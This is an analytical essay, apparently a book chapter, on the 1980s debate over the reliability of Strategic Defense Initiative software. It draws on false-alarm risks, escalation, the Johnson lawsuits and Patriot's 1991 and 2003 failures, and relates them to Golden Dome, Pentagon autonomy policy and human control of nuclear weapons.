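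The effect of a false alarm on SDI's interceptors would have depended on where the error arose. In the NORAD alarms, the sensors worked properly and the error arose in the computers. An interceptor sent after one of the nonexistent missiles would have found no plume to home in on. Brilliant Pebbles, which were to find targets with their own sensors, might not have left their orbits. A sensor fault like the one in 1983, however, could have misled every pebble of the same design.

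A wasted salvo would still weaken the defence. The Eastport group estimated that the United States would lose about a tenth of its orbiting force if every interceptor within reach of the Soviet missile fields fired. The empty carriers would leave gaps in the coverage until the United States could launch replacements.

A real but harmless rocket would be in more danger. The Soviet Union put 90 or more rockets into orbit in a typical year of the 1980s, some of them with crews. A commander would be unlikely to release the defence over a single rocket from a known spaceport, because it does not look like a mass attack. But in a crisis the commander might already have released the defence, and the computers would then choose the targets. A program that classified a crewed Soyuz launch as a missile could kill the crew and convince Moscow that war had begun.

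Soviet officers could also misunderstand a salvo that hit nothing. If radar showed hundreds of rockets leaving American satellites, they would not immediately know whether the rockets were aimed at missiles that did not exist or at Soviet spacecraft. Losing satellites would itself be alarming, since an attacker planning a first strike would want to blind the other side. Borning noted that some proposed defensive weapons would be hard to tell from offensive ones. An X-ray laser launched from a submarine, for example, would look much like the start of a nuclear attack.

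Supporters had a good reply to all this. Phase One's interceptors were not nuclear, so firing them by mistake would waste expensive hardware and require some very difficult diplomacy, but it would not destroy a city. Borning conceded that activating SDI by mistake would not in itself be as serious as firing a missile by mistake. He was more worried that, because SDI would be part of the country's wider strategic forces, a false activation could set off other responses.

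### How sure a commander should be

The disagreement can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that an apparent attack is real, *c* the cost of firing wrongly and *m* the cost of failing to fire at a real attack. If the commander fires, the expected loss is (1 − p)c. If the commander holds fire, it is pm. Firing is better when

pm > (1 − p)c, which means p > c / (c + m)

With invented costs, and *m* fixed at 100, the thresholds are as follows:

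| View of a mistake | Cost of firing wrongly (c) | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The interceptors hit nothing and Moscow stays calm | 1 | 1% |
| Moscow may take the salvo for an attack and respond | 100 | 50% |
| For comparison, a mistaken launch of nuclear missiles | 9,900 | 99% |

People who agree about the sensors and the software can still want opposite policies. Someone who accepts the first row would want a defence that fires even on doubtful evidence, and might see little need for a slow human check, while someone who accepts the second would want the commander to wait for confirmation, even if that meant losing the chance to intercept missiles in their boost phase.

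The record of false alarms affects *p*. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in a calm year is 1 in 1,000. Then a given alarm has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real, and the commander should hold fire even by the standard in the first row. Now suppose a crisis in which the chance of an attack within a month is 5 percent. The system would produce on average one-twelfth of a false alarm in that month, so the chance that an alarm is real becomes

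p = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.083) ≈ 0.38

At 38 percent, the first row calls for firing and the second still calls for waiting.

This helps to explain a disagreement between Borning and Abrahamson. Before Congress required a human decision to open fire, Abrahamson had suggested in testimony that important parts of the system come under automatic control only in a crisis, to make accidents in peacetime less likely. Borning objected that a crisis was the worst possible time for an accidental activation. Abrahamson was right that an alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, but a mistake would also do more harm then, as Borning argued, because a frightened opponent is more likely to respond. Whether automatic control makes sense in a crisis depends on whether the chance of a real alarm rises faster than the harm from a mistake, and nobody had measured either.

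The value of *m* depends on both the attack and the defence. If the defence has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected loss from holding fire is a tenth as large. In the first row, *m* then falls from 100 to 10 and the threshold rises from 1 to 9 percent. In the second row, the threshold rises from 50 to 91 percent. Anyone who accepted the critics' doubts about the software therefore had another reason to want strong evidence before firing.

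### Two defences in orbit

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that SDIO and its contractors had "conducted no serious study" of a situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union both had comparable defences in space. SDIO had assumed in its analyses that American technology would stay ahead. OTA warned that two such systems could give each side a strong incentive to strike the other's defences first, and that even superior technology would not guarantee that the American satellites survived.

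It was surprising that SDIO had not studied how opposing defences would interact. OTA listed three beliefs that could make it rational to deploy Phase One before anyone had proved the later phases. One was that the Soviet Union would join the United States in cutting offensive missiles and moving towards a world dominated by defences, in which both sides would presumably have such systems.

Satellites in low orbit cannot avoid passing near each other. If the Soviet Union had 400 armed satellites in a fleet like that in the Eastport Study Group's calculation, about ten would be within 2,000 kilometres of any American satellite at any moment. Rockets flying at 5 kilometres per second would take up to 400 seconds to cross that distance, but lasers would arrive almost at once.

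Two governments can have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer peace. In an invented example, each side loses nothing if both wait. If only one strikes, it loses 2 because it has risked a wider war, and its victim loses 10 because it now has no defence. If both strike, each loses 6. Let *q* be one side's estimate of the chance that the other is about to strike. Its expected loss is 10*q* if it waits and 2(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 2 + 4*q*, if it strikes. Striking gives the smaller expected loss when *q* is above one-third. A false alarm that raises *q* past that point could therefore lead a side to attack, even though it would not attack an opponent it trusted.

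Tougher satellites would reduce the incentive to strike. If the victim lost only 6 and each side lost 5 in a mutual strike, the suspicion needed to justify striking would rise to two-thirds. But OTA concluded that the designs then under consideration could survive only if the United States had unilateral control of certain sectors of space, which the Soviet Union could hardly accept while protecting its own satellites. The two governments might instead have limited the danger by treaty, but OTA was uncertain whether this was technically or politically feasible.

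### The feared chain of responses

An escalation might begin with a faulty American sensor. The American defence fires, and Soviet computers classify the salvo as an attack on Soviet satellites. The Soviet defence then fires at the American carriers. American officers, already looking for a missile attack, see their defence under fire, as they would expect just before one. Both countries put their nuclear forces on higher alert, and each treats the other's alert as further evidence of a coming attack.

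Borning did not work out this sequence in detail, but he argued that the two countries' warning systems and nuclear forces already behaved like one interacting system. He thought this system had enough human checks in calm periods to absorb a single error, or perhaps a few. In a crisis, officers would be slower to dismiss a warning and quicker to respond to the other side's movements, so the two sides would be more tightly coupled.

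His historical example was from November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In one night, an American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet heading out of the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might trigger NATO's war plan. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on exercise.

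The false alarm of June 1980 partly tested the idea. Pentagon officials saw no noticeable rise in Soviet readiness after the American bombers started their engines. But Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked whether another false alarm could lead to escalating responses.

That result is weak evidence about the risk in a crisis, because a country could have years of harmless false alarms and still face a serious risk in one week of high tension. As a rough illustration, suppose a chain needs four steps, and each response has a 10 percent chance of provoking the next. The chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If tension raises each chance to 50 percent, the chance of all four is about 6 percent, or 625 times as high.

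Nobody seems to have analysed this process in detail for SDI. Borning cited two works from 1983, a book by Paul Bracken on the control of nuclear forces and a mathematical paper by B. Bereanu on how the world's nuclear weapons might activate themselves, but both dealt with offensive forces. The moderator of the RISKS Digest (1988), an online forum about the dangers of computing, responded to newspaper reports that the Pentagon had aimed ground-based lasers at Soviet spacecraft. He asked whether a missile defence might mistake laser bursts on many satellite sensors at once for a launch, in which case an attempt to blind the defence could make it fire.

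### Launch on warning and better sensors

A false alarm would be most dangerous in combination with launch on warning, the practice of firing one's own nuclear missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead lands. Missiles had become accurate enough to threaten the other side's silos, so a government that waited for impact might lose its land-based missiles. By Borning's figures, half the warheads from an American Titan II would land within 1,300 metres of their target, compared with 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III.

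Some officials distrusted the idea. In a 1979 memorandum, William Odom of the White House staff argued that American warning systems were "just not good enough" to support it (National Security Archive, 2019). He added that the missiles would strike empty Soviet silos. The government kept the option anyway, and President Reagan described it in a directive as a useful way to keep Moscow "uncertain". In March 1983 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied that his country was adopting such a policy, although Soviet officials had threatened to do so in response to new American missiles in Europe.

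Richard Garwin proposed a limited version in case American submarines became vulnerable. About 50 Minuteman missiles would launch on evidence from several infrared satellites, and officers would send a coded command to arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that the risk of a random signal matching the firing code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading because many other things could go wrong. The plan would rely on one kind of sensor instead of two, and Soviet radar operators could not know that the 50 missiles coming towards them were unarmed.

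If SDI protected American silos, the President would have less reason to launch before a Soviet attack arrived. But a defence of modest quality would work best against a small, disorganised retaliation by whatever Soviet missiles had survived an American first strike. Soviet leaders who feared such a strike would therefore have more reason to launch their whole force on warning, before American warheads landed.

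SDI's sensors would arguably also have given leaders more time. Early-warning radars could not detect an intercontinental missile until about 15 minutes into its flight. Satellites that tracked warheads through midcourse could confirm or disprove an attack several minutes sooner. If an independent sensor confirmed every real attack but only 1 in 100 false alarms, confirmation would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 0.1 to about 9 percent in the calm year of the earlier example, and from 38 to 98 percent in the crisis.

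That benefit was real, but the boost layer could not wait for midcourse data. Leaders could also use the extra minutes to launch. According to a Pentagon publication, Soviet satellites and radars gave Soviet leaders time to fire their missiles after an American attack had begun. And the two sensors would have to remain independent. Borning warned about "data fusion", in which computers merge many reports into one picture. In June 1980 the officers had caught the error partly because their screens disagreed. A single shared file of tracks, like the one the Fletcher panel proposed, could have removed that clue by showing every centre the same mistake.

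Ashton Carter (1985) described the view that "an ineradicable residue of uncertainty" about nuclear war would remain, however good the equipment and training.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which sponsored the MIT debate on SDI, backed the suit. A district judge dismissed the case in 1984, and Johnson appealed.

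A transcript of the hearing at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985) records his two main arguments. The first was that a peacetime launch on electronic evidence alone would start a nuclear war without Congress, which has the power to declare war. The second was that it would hand the President's judgement to a computer, which Congress could not authorise even if it wanted to. Quoting a Senate report, his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, said that NORAD and the other centres had held 3,703 routine conferences on possible missile warnings from the sensors between January 1979 and June 1980, or almost seven a day.

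The government's lawyer, John Penrose, replied that such military questions belonged to the President and Congress. When he suggested that a nuclear launch could count as limited military action because it would be limited in time, a judge answered, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

One judge asked whether the case would also cover missiles that intercept other missiles. Brisson said it would not, and agreed that "Star Wars" was outside it. Johnson's side thus distinguished retaliatory weapons from interceptors, as SDI's supporters did. The distinction is sensible for judging a weapon's direct effects, but it doesn't address Borning's fear that an interceptor fired by mistake could provoke a retaliatory launch.

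In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Johnson sued again, claiming that the Defense Secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He argued that the President would have no time to decide, so the power to launch would pass unlawfully to subordinates. The case was still before the district court in San Francisco when Borning's article appeared in February 1987. In December 1987 Congress required a human decision for boost-phase interceptors, which Johnson had left out, but allowed subordinates to make that decision.

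## What later weapons, rules and teaching took from the debate

SDI's software was never used in a war, so the nearest evidence on the predictions of the 1980s comes from Patriot, a much smaller American defence. Patriot is an Army system of mobile radars, launchers and interceptors that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles. The Army first fielded it in January 1984. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at the main contractor traced its rules for automatic firing to Safeguard, the anti-missile system of the 1970s. Patriot did not come out of SDI, so its record can be used to test what people said about SDI but is not evidence of SDI's influence.

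### The Patriot clock error of 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look and examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If it finds an object there, it treats the object as a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted whole tenths of a second, and the program had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. By GAO's figures, the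 computer lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, so the error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

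These shifts imply a target moving at 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the Mach 5 that GAO gives for a Scud. After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by 50 percent and Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so a slow clock's error would nearly cancel if it affected both equally. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the program, so the errors no longer cancelled. On his account, this incomplete repair helped to cause the failure.

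The Patriot failure at Dhahran fits David Parnas's warning that a serious fault can survive until real use puts a program in conditions its designers did not plan for. The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the targets were ballistic missiles. The failure also supports his claim that a program's size is not the main problem, since the fault lay in a single conversion.

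But SDI's supporters could fairly say that an ordinary test would have found this fault if someone had left a battery running for a day. The Army did run an endurance test after the war. People also nearly caught the error in time. On 11 February the Patriot project office received performance data recorded by Israeli crews, which showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders had left their own recorders off because they feared the devices would shut the system down. The project office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

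Programmers changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Parnas had said that a war lasting 30 minutes would leave no time for such corrections. This war lasted weeks, and there was still slightly too little time. The clock fault would probably have done less harm in SDI, because the satellites would have run for years in peacetime and operators would have noticed their clocks drifting.

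### The friendly aircraft of 2003

By the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot was much better at intercepting ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put these shootings at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, or two in eleven.

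The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The aircraft's identification transponder was not replying, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a full picture of the airspace.

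The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They followed the rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then wanted another check before each shot, so batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. According to Hawley, radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18.

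A human order started that engagement, yet nobody had decided to shoot. The 1987 law on boost-phase defences leaves room for the same confusion.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot mistakenly fired on coalition aircraft twice, or about once per 20,000 sorties, and those two cases made up nearly a fifth of its engagements. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also found that air-defence units shared information poorly, so that a battery could be "very much alone".

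Hawley doubts that it is easy to provide more oversight. Automation turns operators into monitors, and people are bad at watching for hours while nothing happens and then stepping in within seconds. The Army general who asked for the laboratory's study described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 1991 the Army made the problem worse by cutting crews' training and using less experienced people. Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 paper. He thinks that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He still supports automation against large missile salvos, which would overwhelm people if they had to choose each shot.

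The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for the critics' charge that a person can formally make a decision that a computer has in effect already made. The battery's crew had twice the 28 seconds that the strict SDI timeline gave a commander, and they still approved the computer's mistake. The shootdown also supports Parnas's objection to loosely coordinated battle stations, because the battery was cut off from its neighbours' information and could not correct its error.

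### How far Patriot resembles SDI

A Patriot battery defends a small area against a few short-range missiles. Its crew is on the ground beside it and can restart the computer. Above all, its engineers were able to find faults during the 1991 war and had 12 years to correct them before the 2003 war. SDI would have faced thousands of warheads, probably only once. Patriot's success against missiles in 2003 therefore fits the view of Parnas and the Office of Technology Assessment that software becomes dependable through use, but it is no evidence that a defence on SDI's scale would work the first time.

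The physicist Theodore Postol argued from video recordings that Patriots had missed most of the Scuds they were fired at in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army disagreed. If observers could not agree about a few dozen attempted interceptions after a war, a peacetime estimate of SDI's effectiveness would have been much harder to settle.

Patriot's task is harder in one respect. Its radars scan skies full of friendly aircraft, while SDI's boost layer would have watched Soviet missile fields, where few harmless rockets are launched. Hawley thinks that automatic firing was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, and that the Army was wrong to use it in a more crowded setting. The 18 percent figure is therefore little evidence of how often SDI would have hit the wrong target. The findings on trust and attention apply more widely because they concern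 the operators.

### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

President Donald Trump ordered the missile defence now called Golden Dome in January 2025. In the order, he referred to Reagan's SDI programme and regretted that the United States had cancelled it before it reached its goal. The order, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, calls for protection against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including attacks by major powers.

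The first stage is much more modest. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, said that by 2028 it should deter a limited attack by a rogue nation or a surprise "decapitation" strike meant to kill the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reported that Guetlein estimated the cost at $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully met Trump's order. Guetlein has said that the higher figure does not describe "what we're building". According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, the 2028 version could consist largely of the existing interceptors in Alaska, with Patriot and other ground-based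 batteries added.

The orbiting interceptors are still prototypes. The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies and wants a demonstration in 2028. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* described a contest with four "gates". Companies first test a design and its components, then build something that can fly, prove it works in space, and finally prove it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Guetlein said the Pentagon would decide on production only after the last gate, and that the open question was whether the interceptors would be affordable in large numbers.

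In August he expected every company to pass the first gate. By early December the Pentagon had dropped five companies from parts of the work. El Español's *El Pentágono deja a SpaceX fuera del software que controlará los satélites* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that SpaceX, Turion Space and a General Dynamics subsidiary had been dropped from the group writing the software to control the armed satellites because they had missed performance targets. SpaceX may still compete to build the interceptors. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"* added that the company was still working on software underlying the wider defence.

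The news shows that the Pentagon is testing software at the start. It is not evidence that nobody can write the software, because such a contest is meant to eliminate companies early. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that Golden Dome's first large tests also concentrated on command software and on the links from sensors to weapons. This order of work resembles the Eastport group's advice to SDIO, though no official has publicly credited the group.

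Officials have published little about what artificial intelligence would do in Golden Dome. *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Guetlein described the shield in April as "layered, integrated, and automated", and that Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, promised an open design that could take in AI from American companies. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in command and control. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants a network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. People cannot make decisions that quickly, so they would have to give such a network permission in advance to fire.

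In September, Guetlein gave the clearest account of the human role. He said control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". James Abrahamson had proposed much the same for SDI, but there is no sign that Guetlein took the idea from him. The 1987 law would apparently still require a person to start the firing in the boost phase.

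### The old arguments about the new programme

In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), Bharath Gopalaswamy and Daniel Dant support Golden Dome but think Guetlein left out the hardest part. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the machines may then engage without human approval, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the switch to automatic engagement. Alan Borning had likewise distrusted Abrahamson's plan for automatic control in a crisis.

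They propose writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds under rules that real launches have tested thousands of times. That is a good model for speed, but a false salvo from orbit could alarm a nuclear power, whereas a false siren only sends people to shelters. There are also not thousands of real mass attacks to rehearse against. They also reviewed the programme's contract awards and found funding for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon.

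Physicists have revived the argument about how many interceptors a missile defence would need. The recent study of a 30-second decision time estimated that stopping one solid-fuelled missile would take 4,000 orbiting interceptors. At that rate, stopping ten missiles launched together from the same area would take about 40,000. *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* cites critics who give a similar figure, tens of thousands of satellites for ten missiles. Ashton Carter, Hans Bethe and their colleagues made the same calculations in 1984 for the missiles of that time.

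The orbiting interceptors also resemble Brilliant Pebbles, and Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) draws "a straight line" from that project to Golden Dome's orbital data centres. The idea of many small interceptors survived, but that does not prove today's engineers are working from the old designs.

Supporters argue mainly that technology has improved. The Atlantic Council thinks a comprehensive shield is more achievable now than in the 1980s. Technology has plainly improved in some ways. Reusable rockets have made it much cheaper to reach orbit, companies build satellites by the thousand, and computers as fast as SDI needed are now ordinary products. Cheaper launches and mass-produced satellites make it less expensive to keep a large fleet, of which only a small fraction is within reach of the target at any one time. These advances don't change how long a missile burns, and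 programmers still can't know which decoys an enemy has kept secret.

The smaller aim of the first stage may help more. In 2002 Bowyer noticed that students who accepted Parnas's argument against SDI often still believed that a defence against a handful of missiles could work. He thought they were imagining a large margin of safety, with enough spare interceptors to cover mistakes. Spares help much less if one software fault affects them all. An attack by Russia or China would also use up the margin that makes the first stage plausible, so the difference between the 2028 and 2035 stages matters a great deal.

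### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon.

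Ashton Carter, one of the debate's main participants, signed the directive as Deputy Secretary of Defense. In a 1984 paper, he had expected SDI's boost layer to activate itself. The directive's text does not mention SDI, however, so his signature does not show that it borrowed arguments from the debate.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised weapons used for local defence of a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. The January 2023 revision kept this exemption and extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

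The exemption covers weapons such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and it rests on the same argument about speed that SDI's supporters made. But it depends on a supervisor who can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, and Hawley's evidence suggests that crews often cannot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, later wrote the preface to Hawley's study and called the lessons of Patriot "vital".

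An orbital boost layer might not qualify, because interceptors that attack missiles over another continent are hard to describe as local defence of a base. A version that could choose its own targets would presumably need the senior review and also have to meet the stricter 1987 law.

The directive also requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries and retesting after software changes. Parnas thought nobody could meet such a requirement for SDI. The wording resembles his argument, but military testers had other reasons to write it, including the Patriot shootings.

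Hawley is sceptical of such rules. He writes that air and missile defences had already operated for about 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined the requirement and it had little effect on how the military developed or used these systems. SDIO's promise of a "man in the loop" was just as vague.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

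The American wording is broader than the agreement with China because it covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. Read strictly, it would require people to check the warning data before it reached the President, the kind of check that exposed the false alarm of June 1980. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a President to decide within minutes, based on information that computers alone had assembled.

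In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out the President's nuclear orders. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control, with the United States and Russia voting against it. At the end of 2026 no treaty required human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the understanding between Biden and Xi was not binding.

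These statements use language similar to that of the SDI debate but do not cite it. They also divide offence from defence as Clifford Johnson's lawsuit did, since they cover a decision to use nuclear weapons but not a non-nuclear interceptor that fires by mistake. They would presumably cover a nuclear-armed interceptor or an X-ray laser.

### Parnas on professional responsibility

Parnas argued that it was both unwise and wrong for an engineer who shared his doubts to take part in SDI. *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI") (Parnas, 1987) explained his resignation to German computer scientists, and *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* appeared as a book chapter the next year. SDIO had told him that the programme would end the fear of nuclear weapons by making them obsolete. He concluded that it could not, and thought that a professional who reaches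 such a conclusion has to act on it.

Parnas argued that professionals are responsible for their own actions and cannot leave moral questions to an employer. In his view, they have to ask whether a task benefits society, and whether their work would solve the real problem or merely satisfy the person paying for it. He accepted military work in general but objected to taking money for a goal that the recipient did not believe anyone could reach.

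Parnas said that many of the scientists he consulted did not dispute his technical conclusions, but defended the programme because its funding would advance computer science. He thought this made things worse, since the public was paying for protection and would get research papers instead.

Parnas's argument is convincing against people who privately agreed with him and took the money anyway. It has less force against Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, who could advise SDIO with a clear conscience because they believed a well-designed defence could work. An engineer with doubts might also do more good by staying. When Parnas left the Eastport group, the other members stayed and pushed SDIO towards a simpler structure. Parnas could answer that the group's report also lent the programme credibility. He still did some public advisory work, and later sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology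 Assessment's study.

### SDI as a teaching case

University teaching has drawn on the debate more directly than any weapon or law has. Bowyer built a course module around the 1985 MIT debate with support from the National Science Foundation. The module includes clips of Reagan's speech and of both sides' arguments. He used it with first-year students and final-year computing students. The students reduced each speaker's case to premises and a conclusion, then judged whether one side had answered the other.

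At the end of the module, students discuss whether Parnas was right to resign, whether it is ethical to work on a system one believes cannot do what its sponsors claim, and how a manager should treat an employee who refuses such work. They then compare their answers with professional codes. Under one code, software engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specification and has passed appropriate tests. Parnas's position follows almost directly from that rule if the software is meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, but the specification is much easier to meet if the aim is to make an attacker hesitate.

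Bowyer admits that the codes do not settle the matter. They tell engineers to serve the public interest, and a government may have political reasons to pay for a defence that works badly. Some of Reagan's admirers say that SDI helped to bring down the Soviet Union even though it never worked. In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that an imperfect defence would still make an adversary hesitate. An engineer who accepts such reasoning still owes the public an honest account of what the system can do.

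Bowyer also gave students the newer case of Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the contractor TRW, who alleged that the company had overstated how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. A team that reviewed the software called it "well designed", provided the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys an enemy would use. The software's quality therefore depended on the condition that Parnas had made central to his argument in 1985.

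Teachers also use the Patriot failure at Dhahran. Indiana University's *P415 Reading Assignment* has students read GAO's report on it and concentrate on the causes. Students can calculate the Dhahran fault, which complements the SDI case, where they have to judge software that was never written.

Some of SDI's critics carried their arguments into later disputes over military AI. Jonathan Jacky republished his writings from the period in his collection opposing AI in weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had been active in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and spoke at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2016. In a 2017 article for *Communications of the ACM*, Parnas repeated his objection to AI programs built from rules of thumb. His question about how anyone could know when to trust such programs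 also applies to today's military AI, much of which learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote.
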